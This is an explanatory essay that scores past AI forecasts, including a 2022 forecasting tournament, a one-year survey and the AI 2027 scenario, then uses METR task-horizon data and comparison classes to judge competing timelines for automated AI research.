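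Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but he gave the Millennium question only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

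### The 2022 tournament

The best-designed test of AI forecasts so far began before ChatGPT was released. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

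By mid-2025 the organisers could settle 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four of the AI questions. Three were about language models' scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. The fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which it did in July 2025.

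| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were not independent. The superforecasters made one large mistake, underestimating language models in general, and it affected all four of their forecasts. If the results had been independent, all four would have happened together about once in 32,000 times given the superforecasters' probabilities, and about once in 500 times given the specialists'.

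Both groups expected clean energy to progress faster than it did, so they were not pessimistic about all technology. The superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the specialists predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

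Two simple baselines, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely disasters, which didn't happen. On the AI questions, the no-change baseline would have done very badly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but it still did not beat extending the current trend.

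The organisers had hoped that results on the early questions would show whose views about the distant future to trust. They found no relationship between participants' accuracy and how much they worried about human extinction. The next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

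### Forecasts for a single year

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts over a much shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where a range of measures would stand at the end of the year. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. As a group, they expected much faster progress than the researchers in Grace's surveys. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, analysed the results.

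These forecasters did well on benchmarks. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score had recently jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasters were also almost exactly right about a test of machine learning research. They underestimated scores on professional cybersecurity tasks (they forecast 62%, and the result was 82%) and on using an ordinary computer (60%, and the result was 72.6%). They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix (88%, and the result was 80.9%).

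Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would move its models from medium to high on its own scale of how much they could help someone make biological or similar weapons, and it did. Several forecasters had argued that models wouldn't invent anything truly new. They were probably right about that, but OpenAI's threshold also covered helping beginners, and the models met that part.

Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors forecast had put transformative AI in about 2052, came third of the 421 participants. Those who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. As in the tournament, people who predicted the next year's numbers well did not tend to share any particular view of the long run. A person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that they measure progress towards human-level AI.

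By spring 2026 many people had come to expect fast progress in AI, but they still underestimated it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April. One question was about METR's task time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At 80% success, the longest horizon was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. According to Todd, Anthropic's new Mythos model reached three hours that month, although METR did not add it to its chart until 8 May. The superforecasters had, however, changed direction since 2022, and now expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did.

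### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. He correctly predicted that companies would spend $100 million to train a single model, that many people would enjoy talking to chatbots, that AI systems would work through problems in steps, and that the US would limit sales of advanced chips to China. He thought AI would play the negotiating game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to have much more effect on politics than it seems to have had.

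That success is why many people took Kokotajlo's next scenario seriously. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems that take over AI research during 2027 and are soon far more capable than any person. Kokotajlo considers this scenario more speculative than the first, which mostly continued existing trends, because it tries to describe what happens when AI starts to improve itself. He and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's even-odds date at the time was 2028, and his co-authors' dates were later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, so if he was right, there is about a four in five chance that events will move more slowly than it describes.

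Outsiders began checking the AI 2027 scenario within months of its publication in April 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* found at the end of September that everything the scenario had placed in August had essentially happened, about a month late. Developments predicted to take five months had taken six, so events were moving at about 83% of the predicted pace.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February by the AI Futures Project, compares the pace of actual progress with the project's own scenario for each measurable prediction. If the scenario allowed 12 months for an advance and it took 18, for example, the pace would be 67%. The paper estimates an overall pace of about 65%, or 75% to 84% if each prediction counts equally instead of each category. The biggest surprise was SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The project had expected the best score to rise from 72%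 to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted improvement. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update (2026)* graded the scenario again in August and put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the improvement may come from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the failure on SWE-bench. The update also listed clear misses. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects, as the scenario said it would by mid-2026, and public concern about AI had not changed in the survey used to measure it.

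Their lowest mark was for how much AI speeds up the companies' own software research. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that this was mostly because they now think AI was helping less at the starting point, in early 2025, than they believed at the time. So they were wrong about the present as well as the future, and nobody could have discovered their error about the present by waiting.

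In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reached a very different result in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They started from METR's estimates that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast) and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these, they calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given this less than a 4% chance.

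All of them now think that AI which can replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. Their dates had moved later during 2025. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. These forecasters are careful, have a good record and publish every change, yet their dates moved a year or two later and back again in about twenty months. The November change also relies heavily on one estimate with a wide range. At 1.3 times the old speed, AI would be contributing much less than a factor of 1.7.

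### Other scorecards

The annual State of AI Report, a review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial success counts as half. Kahn and Wiener scored about 45% on predictions up to 33 years ahead, but they chose innovations they considered likely, while the State of AI Report deliberately predicts events that would be news, such as a particular company merger.

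In a count of predictions up to 2024 that gave half credit for partial successes, the forecasters scored highest on what companies would build and how people would adopt it, at 75%, and lowest on investment and geopolitics, at 38% each. Most of their misses predicted events too soon. In 2023, for example, they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training one model within a year, but this took longer. Their most recent batch of ten predictions had two clear hits and five partial successes. The forecasters grade themselves and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial successes.

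Another well-known forecast is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness A Two-Year Scorecard (2026)* leaves that prediction open, with 18 months still to run. It also does not credit his revenue forecast. He had sketched about $100 billion a year, and the lab figures reported in spring 2026 were roughly $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic. By July, according to Todd, the two companies together had passed $100 billion. Whether this is what Aschenbrenner meant depends on which companies count, but his forecast looked much better in July than it had in the spring.

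Rodney Brooks, a sceptic and roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, published a long list of predictions with dates attached on 1 January 2018. They covered self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel. He scores them every New Year's Day and plans to continue until 2050. He correctly predicted that driverless taxis would spread much more slowly than carmakers were then promising.

Brooks predicts that many developments will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. For instance, he predicts that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog will not appear before 2048. This form suits a sceptic, who is right if nothing happens. Someone who predicted in 2018 that no such robot would arrive before 2019 would also have been right, but the prediction would have been uninformative. Brooks's date is late enough to make his prediction risky, so he deserves credit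 if it proves correct. His successful predictions about cars are weak evidence that it will, because software has improved much faster than machines that have to move around in the world.

### Which way the errors run

Simon and Minsky predicted that nearly every advance in AI would come sooner than it did. Recent forecasts have been too early or too late depending on what people were predicting and who made the forecast.

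| Measure | Forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybersecurity tasks, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | most forecasters, according to Todd | 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
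| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem, 2025 | AI Digest survey | 2% | about 0.6% |

Benchmark forecasts have mostly been too low, and the gap widened in 2026. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most people forecast. It scored 94% by September of that year. He blames two mistakes. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, but benchmark scores tend to follow a logarithmic curve at first, and on that curve it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

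Forecasters have underestimated AI most on work that a computer can check. Software can check whether a mathematical proof is valid or a program passes its tests, so companies can train a model on millions of attempts without asking a person to mark them. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster admits expecting models to handle software tasks of this kind about four times as long as those in METR's tests. The real figure seems to be about 20 times. There is less sign of such a leap in work that is hard to check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that many people in the industry had hoped training on mathematics and code would also make models better at messier work, but that in 2025 it mostly didn't.

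Ordinary forecasters slightly underestimated how much people would use AI at work, while famous people in the field expected advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public claims. By September, it had settled five, and only the prediction of Olympiad gold by 2025 was correct. The failures include Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code that year. In the oldest, from 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within about five years, but hospitals are still hiring them.

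Five claims are a very small sample, and those in the ledger are the most publicized, so they are likely to be extreme. Todd looked at a wider set and judges the heads of AI companies less harshly. He thinks that anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well. A reader could apply this rule of thumb to the next such claim, but Todd based it on 18 months of unusually fast progress, and anyone who had applied it to Simon would have expected results far too soon.

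AI companies have earned more revenue than some optimistic forecasters predicted, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI does well on tests but is not very useful. The participants in AI Digest's survey were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, yet they underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half. Even *AI 2027* had its leading company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion. Todd, however, thinks he may have overestimated revenue when he predicted that the leading companies would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

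The effects on the whole economy have so far been small, as most forecasters expected. In early 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably continue much as normal for a while, and in October 2026 he found no large effect on output or employment. That forecast was right, but it was the same as assuming no change, an assumption that did well in the 2022 tournament on everything except AI. A hundred billion dollars a year is a lot of revenue for two companies, but it is only about a third of one per cent of the American economy, so it could quadruple before anyone had to decide whether that assumption had failed.

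## Judging a present claim about AI timelines: a worked example

In November 2026, two people who know AI well gave AI timelines about ten years apart. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, he hosted a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

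Both men used to expect a longer wait. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In April 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu told him in an episode titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, would take three decades. If Erdil means about the same thing by full automation as by AGI, his forecast has moved some 15 years earlier in 19 months.

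### What would make each claim true

Patel's first claim needs a test for "as good as the best humans at AI research", and Lifland and colleagues supply a usable one. An AI company would have to prefer keeping only its AI systems as researchers to keeping only a team of the world's best human researchers. "A couple of years" can reasonably mean by the end of 2028, although Patel thinks it might take a couple of months.

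His second claim is harder to satisfy, because "every field" makes it false if people remain better in just one. It is also unclear whether manual skill, such as a surgeon's, counts. The fair reading is probably that the claim covers only intellectual work and has a deadline of the end of 2030.

"Full automation" could mean that machines can do every job or that they actually do them. If Erdil means the second, he and Patel could both be right. Machines might match every expert in 2030, and hospitals, courts and building firms might then take ten years to hand over the work. Patel (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. A reader with an office job had objected that he saw nothing like this at work, and Patel agreed that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. His claim is about AI research, which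 he thinks companies can automate before ordinary office work.

The two sides disagree more directly about whether AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

| Who | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI researchers alone are worth more to a company than the best human ones alone | end of 2028 | probably over 50% |
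| Patel | AI equals the best expert in every intellectual field | end of 2030 | probably over 50% |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |
| Erdil | AI is more competent than any human expert | before 2029 | about 20% |
| Kokotajlo | AI is more competent than any human expert | before 2029 | over 50% |

Even the 20% figure needs care, because in the conversation itself Erdil gave "maybe" 10% to 20% to a slightly different event, a "software-only singularity" within three years. This means that AI systems improve AI so efficiently that progress speeds up enormously without more computing hardware.

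### Where the dates come from

Patel's first argument is that AI is already speeding up AI research. He cites a METR study of Anthropic, and Anthropic's own report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. He also cites OpenAI's figures showing that, among the tenth of its researchers who use AI most, daily spending on coding agents rose over the summer from about $1,000 each to more than $7,000. Spending indicates how much these researchers rely on agents, but it doesn't measure how much faster their research goes.

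His second argument is that AI's progress in mathematics is a preview of its progress elsewhere. In 2024 AI could barely solve problems from high-school competitions, and two years later it had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Critics reply that AI is good at proving things but has shown little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mostly want methods that work. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in print. A tireless system that had read everything might have done so.

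The example is persuasive, but Douglas knows which ideas turned out to matter. A machine in 2015 would have had to pick them out from thousands of others, and each wrong pick would have used up an experiment.

Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in a software-only singularity. In the 2025 interview, he and Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, when farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed along with the increase in horsepower. In their view, very clever machines will likewise be one of many changes. This is a good reason to expect full automation well after the first brilliant machine, but it would fit 2035 or 2060 about as well as 2040.

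### From 27 hours to a working year

The best-known measurement behind short timelines is METR's task time horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours for 50% success, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The hours measure how long the tasks would take a skilled person, and the model usually works much faster.

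The formula behind Moravec's dates also gives the time needed to reach a longer horizon, starting from the present level of 27 hours. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 2.6 | 9 months (late summer 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Working year | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

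METR's first study found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled roughly every seven months. In a list of the method's limitations, METR (2026) notes that extending that trend gave 2030 as the date when AI could complete tasks that take a person a working month. With the newer rate, the same method gives 2027.

A comparison with an earlier model supports something close to the fast rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Reaching 27 hours 15 months later takes one doubling every 4.2 months, and at that rate the horizon would reach a working year in another 26 months. This is only a rough check because METR changed its tasks in between.

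Errors in the 27 hours matter less than errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR may have recruited stronger people to time the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

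Forecasts based on this trend have done reasonably well so far. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, she thought this was much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure of 27 hours, on harder tasks, is close to her original forecast.

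### What the hours leave out

A 50% success rate is too low for a machine to count as a colleague. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, a difference of about two and a half doublings. If that ratio still holds, requiring 80% success delays the date when the horizon reaches a working year by nine months, from autumn 2028 to mid-2029. Retrying a failed task doesn't always help. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed every time on another third.

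The tasks are also mostly software work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking, a gap of five to seven doublings. If AI improves at the same pace on such work, it is about two years behind its progress on software.

Tests of long tasks are hard to build. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled labour. METR's previous set (METR, 2026) had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Tenfold increases in task length also aren't all equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody can yet say whether going from a week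 to ten weeks will be more like the easier increase or the harder one.

The largest omission is that a working year involves more than a list of tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, so a newly hired freelancer could start on them at once. A researcher's year includes deciding what is worth doing, learning what colleagues already know and noticing that last month's result was wrong. METR has begun to test some of this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

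Data from real work point the same way. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, so their horizon on such work is probably about three hours, a ninth of METR's figure. Their performance is also very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail about 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

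Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success and finds a much wider gap. He puts the horizon in real work at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The benchmark trend implies horizons 33 to 41 times as long for the same companies' models. He also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts.

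Naam's gap is probably real but exaggerated. He estimated the benchmark horizons from another index instead of measuring them directly. He also discusses the objection that some tasks at a company may be impossible. If 15% of them are, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its horizon will look very short however good it is.

### The weakest step

For Patel's claim to hold, AI must master AI research, and this must then produce AI experts in every field within about two years. There is measured evidence for the first step. The second depends on a feedback loop. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, divides this loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, the added labour must produce more useful research, and that research must produce better models.

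Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the latest evidence greatly strengthens the first stage and barely changes the second. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, so a million excellent AI researchers sharing the same number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. Davidson rejects the strongest versions of the objection that chips will limit progress, because research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace without hitting this limit, but he thinks it could still appear later. He therefore considers early automation of research much more likely than he did before, and an explosion afterwards only moderately more likely.

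Even a successful loop would not give AI everything it needs. An AI can test a new training method in an afternoon, but a drug trial takes years, and much of what a good negotiator or farmer knows isn't in any data set. Patel argues that a sufficiently capable AI would learn such things quickly. That may be true, but nobody has measured how quickly it would learn them.

Erdil's weakest step is assuming that AI will spread through the economy roughly as earlier inventions did. A machine as good as the best engineers could help businesses plan the changes needed to use it, which electric motors could not do for the owners who had to rebuild their factories around them.

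### Choosing a comparison class

A comparison class is the set of past cases used to estimate a base rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Two careful readers can start from this fact and both ask how long a machine usually takes to get from a good student's level to an expert's, but choose different comparison classes to answer the question.

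One reader chooses mathematics, where AI took 14 months to go from Olympiad gold, in July 2025, to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Adding another 14 months would give November 2027 as the date for an expert AI researcher.

The other uses driving as the comparison. In October 2005, five robot vehicles finished a 132-mile race across the Nevada desert. In October 2020, Waymo opened driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix, though most cities still had none. The same 15-year interval gives 2041, very near Erdil's date.

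Both readers' arithmetic is correct, so the question is whether AI research is more like driving or mathematics. A driverless car has to be right nearly every time because a mistake can kill somebody, but a researcher can be wrong nine times out of ten if the tenth idea works and testing takes few resources. Many ideas in AI research can also be checked, though less quickly than a proof. Mathematics is therefore the better comparison for Patel's first claim. Driving is better for his second, which covers medicine, law and management, where mistakes have serious consequences and good feedback comes slowly.

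A reader who thinks the two classes fit equally well would do better to put some probability on the next two or three years and some on the late 2030s than to settle on the midpoint of about 2034, which neither comparison supports.

### Should the old forecasts count at all?

There is a serious case for ignoring the track record of past futurists. Kahn and Wiener were imagining machines that nobody could test, while evaluators can now test each new model within weeks. Earlier inventions also did little to design their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that this has changed. In an 11-week study, METR found that a combined test score for Anthropic's models had risen at about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 points a year before. Mowshowitz stresses in his summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating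 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. On this view, direct measurements of current AI are a much better guide than how often futurists were right in 1967.

The evidence is unclear, however. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), explains that METR's central estimate was a speed-up of 1.9 times, but that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9. METR introduced its claim that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up with the words "We guess". Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the central finding. Epoch AI also found faster progress in its own data, but mainly in programming and mathematics.

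Good measurements have not prevented bad forecasts in the past. Moravec was about right on the price of computing, and Toffler's figures for speed were accurate, but they went wrong, or took their biggest risks, when they extrapolated from what they had measured to what they had not. The idea that a technology improves itself isn't new, since Kurzweil built it into his equations in 2001.

It seems reasonable to give current measurements more weight than the record of past predictions for claims about the next year or two and about work that resembles the tests. The record should count for more for claims about later years or other kinds of work.

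### Widening the range

If the fast trend continues, by autumn 2028 AI will succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a working year. Correcting for reliability or messier work makes that date later, while faster research could make it earlier. A rough estimate of a 40% chance that AI matches the best AI researchers by the end of 2028 seems fair, with perhaps 70% by the end of 2032.

If research is automated by 2028, there might be an even chance that AI equals experts in every field by the end of 2030, so the chance of both is 20%. Allowing for the possibility that research is automated in 2029 instead raises the probability of Patel's second claim to about 25%. Erdil's even odds for 2040 look slightly too cautious if he means what machines will be able to do, and about right if he means what they will actually be doing.

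Someone who thinks driving is the better comparison throughout could reasonably halve the first figure. The range is wide because the models behind it are sensitive to their settings. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing how quickly each further doubling gets easier can move the date of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, according to METR's list of limitations. The forecasters also have to choose how long a horizon would be enough. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because, the AI Futures Project explained, a new model had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* conceded that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

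### What to watch for

Each of these observations has a date, and a reader can write down beforehand how far it should move the odds.

| By | Observation | Favours earlier dates | Favours later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | METR's horizon at 50% success | about 170 hours | about 70 hours |
| Autumn 2027 | OpenAI's horizon in real work at 80% success | two hours or more | 40 minutes or less |
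| End of 2027 | Tests of AI that AI has designed | METR's staff adopt some | they still find none useful |
| End of 2027 | Robots folding laundry at about human speed | common in trials | still much slower than people |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher | it chooses research directions well | people still choose them |
| End of 2028 | Hiring at the leading AI companies | they no longer want human researchers | they compete for them as before |

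The numbers in the first two rows follow from doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months. The third row may be the most informative, because judging which test is worth building is close to what a senior researcher does, and METR's other scores could keep rising even if AI couldn't do this. Erdil made the laundry prediction, and he also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, by next year. If both happen on time, he will have shown that he can forecast the near future well, but Patel would have expected them too.

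Someone outside OpenAI should judge the March 2028 row. OpenAI said its research intern could do tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, and two months later its own data showed agents failing at more than half of the tasks that take a few hours. The statements are compatible, since an intern has a supervisor, but they would give readers very different impressions.

### How people misuse the record

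Believers in short timelines often read METR's chart as showing when AI will cause mass unemployment. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes screenshots of it circulating with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. But METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do an eight-hour job. Believers also treat a forecaster's most likely year as a certainty, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* to prevent that misunderstanding. Pointing out that Rutherford was wrong about atomic energy doesn't show that Patel is right about AI.

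Sceptics often quote Simon and Minsky, who expected too much too soon. Their mistakes are a fair warning about claims that reach far beyond the evidence, but a poor argument against extending a measured trend by nine months, especially when recent forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low. Sceptics also cite flat employment figures against claims about what AI can do, but those figures only reflect how employers have used it so far. Some mock forecasters whose dates keep slipping and forget that sceptics revise their dates too, as Erdil did.

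The most common mistake sceptics make is to treat "probably not by 2030" as "not by 2030". An event with a 25% chance of happening is as likely as tossing two heads in a row, and few people would board an aeroplane with a 25% chance of engine failure.
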